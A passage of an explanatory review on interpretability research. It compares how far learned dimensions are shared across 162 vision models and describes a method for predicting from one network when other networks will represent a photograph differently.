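Mahner and colleagues made a much broader comparison and did measure such a baseline. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs in the layer before the output, then factorized the table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. A dimension is a list w of numbers, one per photograph, and the photographs with the highest values show what it represents. Because every model was run on the same photographs, the lists can be compared directly even if the models have different numbers of units.

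They then matched the dimensions of every two models one to one. The universality of a dimension is

U = the average of cos²(w, w′) over the other 161 models

where w′ is the matching dimension in each of those models. They adjusted the result so that a match no better than chance scores 0.

Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the factorization on the same model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below the maximum the method could detect. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because it could mean a moderate match in every model or an excellent match in half of them.

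Volunteers recruited online judged whether the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions had an object or idea in common, a similar appearance, both or neither. They found no pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions and 4 per cent of the most shared. They found a common object or idea, such as animals or food, in 80 per cent of the most shared dimensions.

The unshared dimensions were no less important than the shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the table of similarities. This loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01 over all dimensions). This is a problem for concept explanations, in which a person looks at example images and keeps the concepts that make sense. That person will tend to keep what most networks share and discard what is peculiar to the network being explained.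 But the test measures importance for the similarities between photographs, not for the labels, so the discarded dimensions might matter less to the classification.

Thasarathan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the features most often active in all three of their networks were also the most important, with a correlation of 0.63. But their measure of importance depends on a feature's average activation. A feature that is active on many images tends to have a high average and more chances to be active in all three networks, so the definitions themselves produce some of the correlation.

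Mahner and colleagues also looked for differences in the models' design or training that would explain why some have more universal dimensions than others. The p-values in the table are corrected for multiple comparisons, except those for the two correlations.

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | Correlation −0.04 (p = 0.72) |
| Number of parameters | 162 | Correlation 0.08 (p = 0.31) |
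| Architecture | 64 | No significant difference (p = 0.33) |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 classes | 12 | No significant difference (p > 0.99) |
| Two families of training without labels | 10 | No significant difference (p = 0.065) |
| Training task, same architecture and images | 23 | Significant difference (p < 0.001) |

They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. The lack of any link between universality and model size fits poorly with the claim that larger models converge, though the two claims rest on different measures. Some other negative results are weak because the groups are small. The two families of training without labels differed by 1.76 standard deviations, which would be a large effect if it held up in more than ten models. The training task clearly mattered among the ResNet-50s in the last row, where networks trained to classify objects or scenes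 had the most universal dimensions. Additional training to match human similarity judgements also raised universality in eight of nine models.

The study provides little evidence about closely related classes. Its categories are at the level of "dog" rather than "husky", and 50 dimensions can't describe many fine distinctions. Two networks could share every dimension for animals and still separate ImageNet's 120 dog breeds differently.

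### Predicting disagreement from one network

All these comparisons require at least two networks. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from one network's representation of a photograph whether other networks would represent it differently. They first measured the networks' agreement by finding the 50 ImageNet training images that each network represents most similarly to the photograph. If CLIP shares 20 of its 50 neighbours with DINOv2 and 30 with a supervised vision transformer, the agreement is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5. They then trained a small additional network to predict this number from CLIP's representation alone.

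On new ImageNet photographs, predicted and measured agreement had a correlation of 0.74, so the predictions accounted for a little over half of the variation. Starting from DINOv2 or the supervised transformer gave similar results. CLIP's representation also predicted agreement among three other networks, measured without CLIP's own neighbours, with a correlation of 0.58. Disagreement therefore depends partly on the photograph, and some photographs produce disagreement among many networks.

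The predictions were less accurate on other datasets. The correlation was 0.66 for aircraft, 0.50 for cats and dogs, and 0.41 for satellite images, and it fell to 0.39 on ImageNet photographs with heavy noise. Predicted disagreement also correlated only weakly with how badly a simple CLIP-based classifier did on a photograph (average rank correlation of 0.21 over nine datasets).

Someone explaining a single classifier could use such a predictor to flag photographs for which the explanation may not carry over to other networks. Training the predictor still requires those other networks, and the ones in this study differ in their data and training methods, so the predictor may not work for networks that differ only in their random seed. Networks can also agree on a photograph's neighbours but rely on different evidence. Two networks could place a husky among the same 50 photographs even if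 one relies on the ears and the other on the coat, because most of the dogs in them would have both.
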